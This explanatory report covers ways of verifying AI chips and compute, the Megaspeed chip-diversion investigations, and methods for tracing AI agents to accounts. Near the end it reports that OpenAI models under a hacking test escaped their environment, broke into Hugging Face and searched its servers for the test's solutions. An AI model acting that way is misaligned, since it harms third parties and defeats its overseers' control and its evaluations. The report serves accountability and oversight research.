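The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require some form of checking for exported AI chips. It is now part of the House's final version of the annual defence bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that a senior House Republican released the text on 8 December and that a vote could follow that week. As of 9 December,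 the Act was not yet law.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026, though the final wording may differ. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes that version at length. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent to a foreign country or transferred within one. The department would choose the mechanism, such as location pings or periodic visits to the customer's site. It would also have to write a rule requiring reports when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip had stayed out of forbidden countries, or when there was evidence of tampering. Stronger mechanisms could take up to four years, because the department would have two years to assess them and two more to require them.

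Rehman, who has no legal training, makes the sound objection that an owner who knows the date of a "periodic" visit can move things beforehand, so inspections should be random or at very short notice. She also points out that the bill would allow but not require the department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and end-user. That optional record is the most useful part of the bill for tracing responsibility. Without it, the department would hear about suspicious chips but have no standing list of who was supposed to have them. The requirement does not cover chips that American companies buy and use at home.

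The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress in March 2026 that the mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, later said that Nvidia staff had told him in technical discussions that the company could comply. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia's decision to require its own tool is better evidence than Foster's recollection. It suggests that checking location is practical when the customer cooperates, but gives little indication of whether it is practical otherwise.

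### Signed statements about software

Location software shows where a chip is, and attestation can show what software it is running. An attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a device about what it is or what it ran. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key, and the chip calculates a hash of its firmware, the basic software that controls it. When a checker sends a random number, the chip uses its key to sign that number together with the hash, so nobody can pass off an old reply as new. The checker confirms the signature and compares the hash with the manufacturer's list of approved versions.

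Fleet Intelligence also includes this check. Nvidia runs an online service that compares the chips' evidence with Nvidia's reference files. A valid result shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware, but not what the customer computed. A company training a model to detect tumours and one training a model to commit fraud could produce identical results.

Some firms are trying to extend the signed record to the whole job. In the May 2025 talk *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains* (Morrison, 2025), Tina Morrison of the start-up EQTY Lab described software that runs inside a protected area of Intel and Nvidia processors. The software issues certificates recording which data and code a job used, where it ran and who ran it. The company demonstrated this on MindEye 2, a model that reconstructs what people saw from their brain scans. An outside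 auditor could confirm that the job ran on Intel and Nvidia chips in North Carolina without seeing the model or the data.

Morrison put the overhead at 10% of the computing cost. This is a vendor's figure from one demonstration, and the overhead might be different for a large training run. At the same rate, a $140 million training run would cost an extra $14 million.

Attestation covers only the chips that take part. A developer could produce a valid certificate for a training run on 5,000 chips while using another 40,000 for a run it does not disclose. To rule that out, an inspector needs evidence from chips that the developer did not choose.

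### Snapshots for an inspector to find

Shavit's scheme would make each chip record that evidence during training. A large model is too big for one chip, so each chip holds a piece of it, a list of parameter values that changes with every training step. At random moments, the firmware would pause the chip and copy that piece to the owner's storage. It would also calculate a hash of the copy, then either keep the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to or sign it and send it to a server the inspector trusts. The hash reveals nothing about the model, but only the original piece will match it.

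Months later, an inspector picks a chip at random, checks its serial number, looks for signs of tampering and reads the stored hashes. For each hash, the developer must produce the matching piece of the model and a training transcript, which contains the training data in order, the settings, and the checkpoints (full copies of the model saved during training). The inspector and developer then re-run a few short stretches of the training on a neutral cluster, cut off from outside networks, to confirm that the transcript leads to that piece of the model. The cluster reports whether the checks succeeded, and the inspector never sees the raw data.

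The inspector doesn't have to visit every chip. If 1% of an owner's chips took part in an undeclared run, the chance that 300 chips chosen at random include at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

This holds whether the owner has 50,000 chips or a million, but a run of a given size takes up a smaller share of a larger fleet. A run on 1,000 chips uses 1% of a fleet of 100,000 but only 0.1% of a fleet of a million. In the larger fleet, it takes about 3,000 inspections to be 95% sure of finding one of the run's chips.

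A chip that took part must also have saved a snapshot during the run. Shavit's formula allows for this. For a run that lasts as long as the interval between inspections, it becomes

$$s \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log\left(1 - q\,(1 - e^{-fT})\right)}$$

where $s$ is the number of chips to inspect, $p$ the desired chance of detection, $q$ the share of chips in the run, $f$ the average number of snapshots per chip per day, and $T$ the length of the run in days. With one snapshot every ten days and a run of 30 days, a participating chip has a 95% chance of holding at least one. The 300 inspections then become 314.

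Shavit also estimated how many inspections this would take worldwide. He assumed that there were ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and that inspectors should have a 90% chance of finding a run of about $10^{25}$ FLOP within 30 days. They would need to check about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 whom the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Larger runs are much easier to catch. Finding one of $1.27 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP among ten million H100s would take about 6,000 checks a year.

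These figures overstate the protection somewhat. A snapshot from early in a forbidden run looks like one from a legal run that stopped in time, so Shavit guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the legal limit. An inspector can compensate by halving the limit. Several owners could also pool small shares of their chips for a forbidden run, and inspectors would then have to sample all the owners as if they were one.

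A harder problem is that scientists use the same chips for other work, such as climate modelling. Shavit knew of no simple way to distinguish this work from AI training on the chip, so his plan has to exempt some chips. Its guarantee covers only those that the owner lets inspectors monitor. A developer with a legitimate climate-modelling business could therefore hide a training run on its exempt chips.

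### Testing a training transcript

This works only if a government can recognise a false transcript. It could check one by repeating the whole training run, but if it did so routinely, it would spend as much on computing as all the developers it checked. The results also wouldn't match exactly, because small hardware variations make every run slightly different.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for cheaper tests. They call the goal a "proof of training data", a procedure by which a developer convinces an outsider that particular data produced a particular model. Their main test uses a side effect of training: for a while, a model predicts text it has just trained on unusually well. They measure this with a memorisation score,

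$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on unseen data} - \text{loss on } d$$

where $d$ is a piece of training data, $W$ is a checkpoint, and loss measures how badly the model predicts. In a true transcript, the score for each batch of data tends to be highest at the checkpoint saved just after the model trained on it, and then fades. If the developer invented the checkpoint or left out much of the batch, the jump is missing or too small. From a sample of the data, the inspector can estimate the largest share of a batch that the developer could have skipped.

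Choi and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and in two models from the Pythia research series, with 70 million and 1 billion parameters. The pattern was clearer in the larger Pythia model, which is encouraging, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1,600 times as many parameters as that model. Their method also requires the developer to commit in advance to the random numbers that set the model's starting values and the order of the data. Otherwise, the developer could construct a false history after training that ends at the same model.

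The checks can add as little as 1.3% to the compute of the original run. For DeepSeek-V3, that would be about 36,000 chip-hours, or $72,000 at the rental price the company assumed of $2 per chip-hour.

Choi and colleagues say that their methods are not provably robust. The tests are also nearly certain to miss a change of just a few documents, so they are much better for checking whether a company trained on twice as much data as it declared than whether a particular manual ended up in the training data. The inspector also has to see the data and the model. Shavit's neutral cluster would reduce that exposure, but someone would have to build one that both sides trust.

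### A supervisor sealed in with the chip

In 2025 the British research agency ARIA commissioned a more ambitious design. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduces it, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the engineering. The central parts are a "guarantee processor" and a secure enclosure that holds both it and the AI chip. Manufacturers could design these into new chips or add them to existing ones.

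*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how the small processor would watch every instruction and data transfer, and prove to outsiders that the work stayed within agreed limits without revealing the work. It could count FLOP, cap the size of a dataset, check the design of a model or refuse to run without a licence. It could therefore stop a violation that Shavit's inspectors would find only afterwards.

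For tracing, the modules' ability to count computation matters more than their ability to stop it. A signed total from the machine would be stronger evidence than the developer's declaration, and more exact than the upper limit a cloud company can calculate from chip-hours. *Toward a Global Regime* describes the modules as conceptual, and experts disagree widely about whether they would work between rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports estimates that range from production at scale in two years, for tens of millions of dollars, to "total impossibility".

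The board also describes power meters and network monitors, which are simpler devices that detect tampering and sign their readings. Owners could fit them to machines they already have. Cloud providers often collect similar measurements, but a signed reading would be harder to alter later. These devices could not show what the chip was computing.

| Mechanism | Stage | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
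| Worldwide registry of owners | Proposal | Who owns a chip |
| Location by delay | Product | That a chip is within a certain distance |
| Attestation of firmware | Product | That a chip is genuine and its firmware approved |
| Attestation of a whole job | Vendor demonstration, 10% overhead | Which code and data ran, and where |
| Proof of training data | Research prototype, from 1.3% overhead | Whether the declared data fits the model |
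| Stored snapshots with inspections | Proposal | Whether a chip took part in an undeclared run |
| Sealed supervisor processor | Proposal | Total compute, and compliance with set limits |

### From a machine to a name

None of these mechanisms identifies a person by itself. Suppose the Singapore company with 2,000 rented chips uses them in Malaysia for a training run it never declares, and an inspector finds a snapshot there. The inspector can get a serial number and a hash from the chip, and perhaps the date of the snapshot. A registry would connect the serial number to the data centre's owner, which did not train anything. The owner's booking records would show that the Singapore company had that machine on that date. The inspector would still need the ownership documents to identify the developer in Hangzhou behind the nominee shareholder.

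The snapshot links the run to a model, which billing records can't do. A genuine transcript ends with the finished model, and the model's hash can be compared with the one in the developer's European documentation or with the hash of a copy that investigators found on a seized server.

Snapshots would do little to help find the intruder who rented eight H100s for a week to attack a hospital. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, 300 random inspections would have about a 1% chance of finding a snapshot from one of those eight. That snapshot would match a free model that anyone may download, so it would not look suspicious. If investigators had already used the hospital's logs to trace the attack to the servers, the snapshots could confirm which model ran on them, but investigators would still need the cloud company's customer file to get the intruder's name.

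### Security, surveillance, cost and older chips

Buyers worry that a chip able to report on itself could also spy on them or let a foreign government switch it off. PC Guide reported that when Nvidia introduced its monitoring software, it said its chips contain no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. Customers also install the software themselves. Nvidia's reply works less well for a supervisor processor that is designed to refuse to run some jobs. Shavit suggests using security components with published designs, which buyers can examine. The UN board wants several countries to audit the hardware and software together.

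A chip's owner may also be the one attacking it. Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, and that remote reports alone won't restrain a well-funded state. He relies on most such attacks leaving damage that an inspector can see. The hardest cases therefore require physical visits, but a government may refuse to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. As an alternative, he suggests removing the storage drives and taking the chips selected for inspection to a neutral site.

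The scheme's scope matters more for surveillance than its technology does. Shavit would monitor only data-centre chips, and considers it unacceptable to police people's own computers. Companies have a weaker claim to privacy over their data centres than people have over their laptops, although the location and capacity of a military or intelligence cluster could be a state secret. The UN board calls this the "transparency-security tradeoff". Hashes protect the contents of a job but can't hide the existence of the chips.

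How much snapshots slow a run depends on how often the chips pause. In a run on 38,000 H100s, one snapshot per chip every ten days means 3,800 pauses a day, or one about every 23 seconds. If each pause lasted a second (an assumed figure) and all the other chips had to wait, the run would lose more than 4% of its time. With a tenth as many snapshots, it would lose less than half a percent, but in the 1% example the inspector would have to check about 1,150 chips instead of 314. The developer also has to store each checkpoint, which may take up terabytes, until the inspector comes.

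The objection about older chips is the hardest to answer. Hundreds of thousands were already in use when Shavit wrote in 2023, and many lacked the necessary security features. Fleet Intelligence can monitor Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but its attestation works only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, according to Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*. So a company could use H100s to train a model above the American threshold without any attestation from Fleet Intelligence.

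Shavit expects old chips to matter less as new ones get faster. That is probably right for the largest models, whose developers need the newest hardware to compete. But old chips may remain useful for training models of a fixed ability, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute required. Governments could still list old chips in a registry if they could find them, and owners could fit them with signed power meters. These measures would show that the chips exist and how heavily they are used, but other evidence would be needed to show what they trained.

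## Evidence gathered from outside: trade data, public contracts and inspections

Researchers and journalists can collect evidence about chips without the owner's help. This matters because an owner who wants to hide old chips will not list them in a registry or fit them with power meters. The chips had to cross borders to reach the owner, and importers have to declare their goods to customs. Public universities often publish what they buy, and satellites can photograph a large data centre.

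### Chips in university contracts and customs data

*Covert Compute* (C4ADS, 2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data to look for Nvidia chips that had reached China despite American export controls. C4ADS is a non-profit group in Washington that investigates illicit trade.

C4ADS found in the government records that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were small items in contracts worth millions of dollars, and came through what C4ADS calls "uncredentialed companies". Most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. In the trade data, C4ADS found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The chips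 in the government records cost an average of about $30,000 each. At that price, the average shipment held about nine chips, or roughly one server.

The contracts are better evidence for tracing than the customs forms because they name the buyer, who is probably also the user. The recipient on a customs form may be a freight company or a trader who will resell the goods. Neither record shows what anyone computed, but the quantities rule out some uses. If all 56 chips were H100s working together at 40% of their peak speed, they would need about 14 years to reach $10^{25}$ FLOP, which is far too long for training a leading model.

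C4ADS considers its totals almost certainly too low, because the government records cover only six months and it counted only chips that a document explicitly mentioned. The second limit matters a lot for trade data because customs codes put AI servers in the same broad categories as ordinary computers. A researcher therefore has to search the written descriptions for product names, which a smuggler can leave out by writing "computer parts".

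Other evidence suggests that the undercount is very large. Epoch AI cites a Financial Times report that smugglers moved over $1 billion of AI chips between April and July 2025, more than 60 times C4ADS's two totals combined. The US Justice Department has also indicted employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, accusing them of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China through an intermediary. The shipments C4ADS found also may not be typical of the rest, because it could find only those whose senders had named the product, and more careful smugglers may use other routes.

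### Data centres seen from above

Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers database estimates the power and computing capacity of large data centres partly from satellite images of their cooling equipment. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so a large data centre needs rows of this equipment, usually on the roof or beside the building, where a satellite can photograph it. Epoch AI counts the fans, measures their diameter and estimates how much heat they can remove. This gives the site's approximate power capacity and, with an assumption about the type of chip, its computing capacity. Epoch AI checks the power figure against construction permits, generator permits and company announcements, which usually also identify the owner.

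Epoch AI warns that the true capacity may be half or twice its estimate from cooling equipment, because a photograph doesn't show how fast the fans turn. An estimate of 100 megawatts could therefore mean anything from 50 to 200 megawatts, enough for 40,000 to 160,000 H100s at 1.25 kilowatts each, not counting the power used for cooling. An investigator could use this method to tell a leading developer's cluster from an ordinary data centre, but would not notice 20,000 missing chips.

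Images can contradict what a company has told the authorities. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American advocacy group, photographed xAI's data centre in Memphis with a thermal camera and found 33 gas turbines giving off heat, while the company had applied for a permit for 15.

Permits are less reliable for identifying the companies involved. The filings for Meta's large data centre in Louisiana named a subsidiary, Laidley, LLC, so a reader needed Meta's own announcement or a good source to connect them to Meta. Companies that rent space in someone else's building are even harder to identify, because tenants need not be identifiable from the roof or named in the building permit.

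### Megaspeed's owners on paper

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, is one of these tenants. Within three years it became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. American and Singaporean authorities have been examining whether some of its chips ended up in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*.

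The company's registered owners are easy to trace. It began as an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, and its founders incorporated it in Singapore in September 2015 as 7Road International. Liang (2026), in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, reports that it has changed owners twice since then. In March 2023 it took the name Megaspeed and passed to Huang Le Limited. That November, a newly formed Singapore company, Swiftdata, became its sole owner. The register lists Tan Yong Pong as the only director of both Megaspeed and Swiftdata, and his whereabouts are unclear. When reporters visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026, they found an interior design firm.

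It is much less clear who ran the company. Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, was its managing director from March to November 2023, according to Liang. Yet both governments describe her as its chief executive in June 2025, and *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, also calls her one of the company's "key controllers". Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. The police later concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role.

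C4ADS tried to trace Megaspeed's ownership beyond Swiftdata and found a network of ultimate beneficial owners who "may have ties" to China. Under the 2023 licence test, if Megaspeed's headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, later sales to it without a licence would have been violations even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. In a letter to the Commerce Department, Senator Tom Cotton (2025) summarised a New York Times investigation that found near-empty offices in Singapore and Malaysia and executives who mostly lived in China. These findings are some evidence of where the headquarters was. A shareholder's nationality alone would not settle whether a licence was needed, because the test depends on where companies are based.

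Nvidia approved Megaspeed within four days of the company's launch in 2023, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). That left Nvidia little time to look into the company first.

### Why the totals range from $2 billion to $13 billion

News reports give at least four figures for Megaspeed's dealings in Nvidia hardware.

| Total | What it counts | Record behind it |
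|---|---|---|
| Nearly $2 billion | Purchases by one Malaysian subsidiary, reported in October 2025 | Trade records from the data company ImportGenius |
| At least $4.6 billion | Imports by Megaspeed's affiliates, from 2023 to November 2025 | Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, compiled by Big Trade Data |
| Over $4.8 billion | Purchases over two years | Not stated |
| $13.3 billion | Contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions in 2024 and 2025 | Megaspeed's internal records |

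The lowest figure, published by The New York Times and reproduced in World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, covers a single subsidiary. Bloomberg's $4.6 billion covers more companies, two countries and a longer period. Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* adds that this money bought 136,000 chips, more than half of them from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The value and quantity are at least consistent, since they imply a plausible price of about $34,000 per chip. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) gives the $4.8 billion figure and attributes it to earlier reporting.

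The largest figure measures something different. Reuters reviewed the company's internal records, and The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) describes what went into the sum. It includes refundable deposits, agreements for computing capacity that run to 2028, and about $300 million in contracts between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia. The same servers can therefore count several times. Suppose a customer lends Megaspeed $100 million, Megaspeed buys servers with it, and the customer then signs a $100 million contract to rent them. The records would show $300 million in transactions and only $100 million of hardware. (A fifth figure, the $16.7 billion in the headline of AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), is the same $13.3 billion in Singapore dollars.)

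The customs total is the best of the four for counting chips, because it records goods that arrived. The internal records are more useful for identifying the other parties. They contain many transactions with Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, including billions of dollars in refundable deposits. Reporters had already found a connection between Alibaba and Megaspeed in public documents. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, traced it through the two companies' subsidiaries, using sources that included Megaspeed's 2024 accounts.

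The trade records and the internal records also both lead to a supplier linked to Inspur, a Chinese server maker under American sanctions. Together they are stronger evidence than either alone, because different people prepare customs forms and company ledgers, and they have different reasons to be accurate.

### Chips that nobody can place

Reporters and officials compared the imports with the capacity of Megaspeed's known data centres and found too little room for all the chips. Epoch AI, citing Bloomberg, puts the apparent shortfall at the company's Malaysian sites at tens of thousands of chips.

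At 1.25 kilowatts each, 136,000 H100s would draw 170 megawatts before cooling, and Blackwell chips draw more. Megaspeed had 68.4 megawatts at a Malaysian site run by Bridge Data Centres, which belongs to the investment firm Bain Capital. That could power at most about 55,000 H100s, even without cooling, so the rest would have needed about 100 megawatts elsewhere.

The missing chips might be somewhere legal. Megaspeed had seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets, so reporters may not have known about every site. Some chips may have been waiting for installation. A server that entered Malaysia and later moved to Indonesia could also appear twice in a total compiled from both countries' customs records. The shortfall is a good reason to investigate, but showing that any chips had gone to China would require counting the chips themselves.

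In November 2026 Bloomberg found Blackwell chips in China and reported, in a story carried by Free Malaysia Today, that two Chinese firms had installed them in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. This is the most damaging outside evidence so far, but it doesn't show that these were the chips Megaspeed had imported into Malaysia. Showing that would require matching serial numbers or shipping documents.

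### What inspectors found

In an end-use check, export-control officers visit a site to confirm that goods are where the buyer said they would be and that the buyer is using them as declared. On 24 June 2025, officers from the US Bureau of Industry and Security carried out a check at Megaspeed, with Huang present. The Ministry of Home Affairs describes the check as voluntary. The servers under investigation had already passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia, so officers visiting the company in Singapore could get answers and documents but could not count the machines.

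American officials found restricted chips at a Malaysian data centre, still in their boxes, according to Cotton's summary of the New York Times report. This is equally consistent with the company being slow to install the chips and with it planning to send them on.

Malaysian officials have also visited data centres where Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix is a tenant. Malaysia's trade ministry denied suggestions that these visits had cleared Megaspeed. Tan (2026) reports in *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* that the visits were part of the ministry's routine monitoring of the industry, and that it was still reviewing whether anyone had improperly re-exported the chips.

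An inspection is good evidence only for the day it took place. Tom's Hardware describes smuggling schemes in which companies removed chips from their servers after an inspection, and an accusation that DeepSeek set up "ghost" data centres in Southeast Asia to pass audits before shipping the chips onward. Unannounced return visits or location software would reduce this risk.

An inspection can also become outdated when a tenant leaves. Bridge ended its contract with Megaspeed after the American investigation began and gave the 68.4 megawatts to another cloud company, according to *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* in Tom's Hardware. Any earlier inspection of Megaspeed's machines there would no longer show where they are.

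### Who used the chips

The records show that Swiftdata is Megaspeed's registered owner and that companies in Megaspeed's group imported billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware. None of the published records gives a full list of customers or shows which models the chips trained or ran. According to Crypto News Navigator, Megaspeed leased capacity to Alibaba at many of its Southeast Asian sites, which would explain at least some of the deposits and long contracts with Apex.

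The missing information could matter a great deal because 136,000 chips in a single cluster, running at H100 speeds and 40% of peak, could perform $10^{26}$ operations in about three weeks. This is an upper limit, since Megaspeed's chips were spread over several sites and customers may have used them for ordinary business software. There is no evidence that anyone attempted a computation this large.

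Before the November 2026 rule on remote access, even proof that Alibaba trained its models on these chips would not by itself have shown an export violation. Investigators therefore had to determine whether Alibaba used chips in Malaysia over the internet or the chips themselves went to China. Both arrangements would produce large imports and payments from a Chinese company.

Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American and local law. Nvidia has repeatedly said it found no evidence of diversion, according to Thairath Online, a Thai news site. But Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, a month after American investigators asked for its sales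 records. The public customs total runs to November 2025 without a monthly breakdown, so it doesn't show how much hardware arrived after Nvidia stopped selling.

### Two investigations, each missing the other's records

The Commerce Department opened the American investigation, the older of the two, in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to a joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). After the June 2025 inspection, the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation.

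Singapore's police and customs began their own investigation of Megaspeed in February 2025. Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, so they were looking for false declarations in the purchase of servers, an offence under its own law. The Ministry of Home Affairs says that Singapore first learned of American interest in the company on the day of the June inspection. By that account, both governments had been investigating it for about four months without Singapore knowing of the American inquiry.

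To prove a declaration false, the Singaporean police had to show that servers declared for Malaysia had gone somewhere else. They needed records from the countries where the servers came from and where they ended up, especially information about Supermicro, which they say gave only limited cooperation. They asked the American authorities for help in July 2025 and several times from September onward, but by November 2026 had received little. The American statement, published five days after Singapore's, does not mention these requests.

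In February 2026, the police concluded that they had insufficient evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for the inaccurate information, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering Singapore. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people remains open. None of the six has been in the country since the investigation began.

Singapore has had more success with other server buyers. By July 2026 it had charged four people and four companies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges* (2026). Three of the companies belonged to a group called Aperia, and three of the people were its key officers. Investigators identified the fourth person as the controller of the remaining company. So police can trace a company to the people behind it when they can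 obtain the evidence and bring the suspects to court.

On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department took administrative action by placing Megaspeed, four of its subsidiaries, Swiftdata and Apex on the Entity List. The government will normally refuse licences to supply them. Bot Mutiny points out that the department based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not say that any had occurred. As of 1 December, the American authorities had announced no charges in the case, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*.

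### Why years of evidence had not settled the matter

Part of the delay arises because a conviction requires more proof than a listing. A government can put a company on the Entity List because its pattern of purchases looks dangerous, but prosecutors in a criminal trial have to prove what particular people did and knew. Import totals are weak evidence of that.

The trail also had a gap at the most important step, the possible shipment of chips from Malaysia to China. Malaysia requires no permit to import AI chips, and according to Tan it began requiring one to export or re-export high-performance American AI chips only in July 2025. By then the Commerce Department had been investigating for months. If someone sent chips on to China before July 2025, investigators could not detect it from a missing permit, because none was required. They would have to rely on customs declarations, which a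 smuggler has reason to falsify, or on shipping and warehouse records.

More totals of the same kind would not help much. The $13.3 billion in internal records tells investigators far more about Megaspeed's business partners than the earlier trade data did, but it has the same weakness as evidence of diversion: a sum of money has no location. Serial numbers would be far more useful, and inspectors could check a random sample of them, as in Shavit's scheme. Suppose 20,000 of the 136,000 chips had gone. If an inspector chose 20 serial numbers at random from the sellers' lists and asked to see those chips, the chance that at least one would be missing is

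$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{20{,}000}{136{,}000}\right)^{20} \approx 0.96$$

A missing chip would not prove smuggling, since Megaspeed might have sold it lawfully. But investigators could then expect the company to name the buyer and show the contract, and they would have a specific chip to trace.

The inspector must choose from the sellers' lists, because Megaspeed's own list could leave out anything it had sent away. The same problem affects the inventory that Megaspeed announced on 12 November 2026, for which it has hired an American law firm to count its chips and verify its export compliance. The firm will find a shortfall only if it compares its count with what others sold to Megaspeed. Nvidia may not have a complete list, because it sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors and server makers. Companies like Supermicro, from which Singapore's police have been trying to get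 information since 2025, may have some of the missing entries.

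## Tracing an AI agent to an account and a payer

Even a full list of Megaspeed's customers would not show which of them carried out a particular fraud or break-in. Investigators start with evidence from the victim, such as a message, a phone call or a server log. If an AI agent did the harm, they need to find the account it ran on and who paid for it.

### Two investigations of one break-in

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, describes many thousands of automated actions. The company logged more than 17,000 events and used an AI model to reconstruct what had happened, but it did not know which model powered the agents, or even whether the intruder had used a commercial service or a downloaded model.

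The agents were OpenAI's. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model. The models had got out of their test environment and searched Hugging Face's servers for the test's solutions.

OpenAI's later technical report describes how the two companies discovered that they were investigating the same break-in. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's security staff to investigate strange activity inside their network. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service, and told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the break-in. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI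 server and the same storage account.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to show how evidence about an agent is split between the victim and the vendor, the company that hosts the model. The victim sees what the agent does, but not the account behind it. The vendor can link each model call to an account, but doesn't see what the agent does elsewhere. Hugging Face's evidence was somewhat better than this suggests, since it included the name of an OpenAI server. But a server's name may only identify another victim, and Hugging Face had no standard way to ask OpenAI to check.

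A week passed between the end of the break-in and the match, even though both companies wanted an answer. Outsiders needed OpenAI's cooperation to learn more, and a developer with something to hide could have refused it. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators from two research organisations spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what the agents had done.

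### Searching a vendor's logs for a planted signal

Chocron and colleagues propose a standard procedure for connecting an agent's behaviour with an account. An "authority", such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, acts for the victim. The operator, who holds the account, doesn't have to cooperate or even know about the search. There are four steps:

1. The authority puts a distinctive signal into something the agent will read, such as a reply to its message or a file on a server it is exploring.
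2. It notes when the agent read the signal, and sends the signal and a narrow time window to each participating vendor.
3. Each vendor searches the model calls from that window for the signal.
4. The vendor ranks the matching sessions, each of which is linked to an account. It can then warn or suspend the account holder, or pass the result to the authority for a legal investigation.

Suppose a scam agent is exchanging messages with a pensioner. The police take over the pensioner's side of the conversation and mention a made-up reference code, RMA-7T4Q19, at 14:03. To write a reply, the agent has to send the message to its model, so the code appears in the model vendor's log beside an account number.

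Tracing an agent is harder when it can't be contacted and chooses where to go next. The authority must predict its route and leave signals along it, for example on servers that a hacking agent seems likely to try. If the prediction is wrong, the agent never reads the signal and the trace fails, but nobody is wrongly accused.

The authority doesn't always have to plant anything, because any passage the agent has read will work if it is long enough to be unique within the time window. The match on 20 July was similar, because both companies held the same stolen credentials. If Hugging Face could have requested a search for those credentials on 13 July, it might have found the agents' owner a week earlier. But the search would have had to cover OpenAI's internal tests as well as its customers' accounts.

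An exact code can easily get lost. Speech recognition may mishear it, and an agent that summarises what it reads may leave it out. Chocron and colleagues therefore also tested signals made from properties of the content, such as the subject of a web page or the mood of a caller. Since each property is common on its own, the authority secretly chooses several from a list, and the vendor looks for sessions that contain at least a minimum number of them. A list of 30 properties gives

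$$\binom{30}{5} = 142{,}506$$

possible sets of five.

### Tests on conversations, web pages and hacking

For the conversation tests, Chocron and colleagues had a language model write 200,000 twelve-turn exchanges between a person and an agent, then rewrite some of the person's turns to include the chosen properties. For the web tests, they added signals to pages from a sample of 10,000 in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. For the hacking tests, they built an agent on a small model, Qwen 3.5-9B, and allowed it up to 20 turns to find a hidden piece of text on each of fifteen practice websites with deliberate security flaws.

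When nobody tried to hide the exact codes, the search recovered every one planted in a conversation or in a practice website's responses. On ordinary web pages, the result depended on where the code was. The best-placed codes in visible text reached the model in more than 60% of cases after a second language model extracted the page's content.

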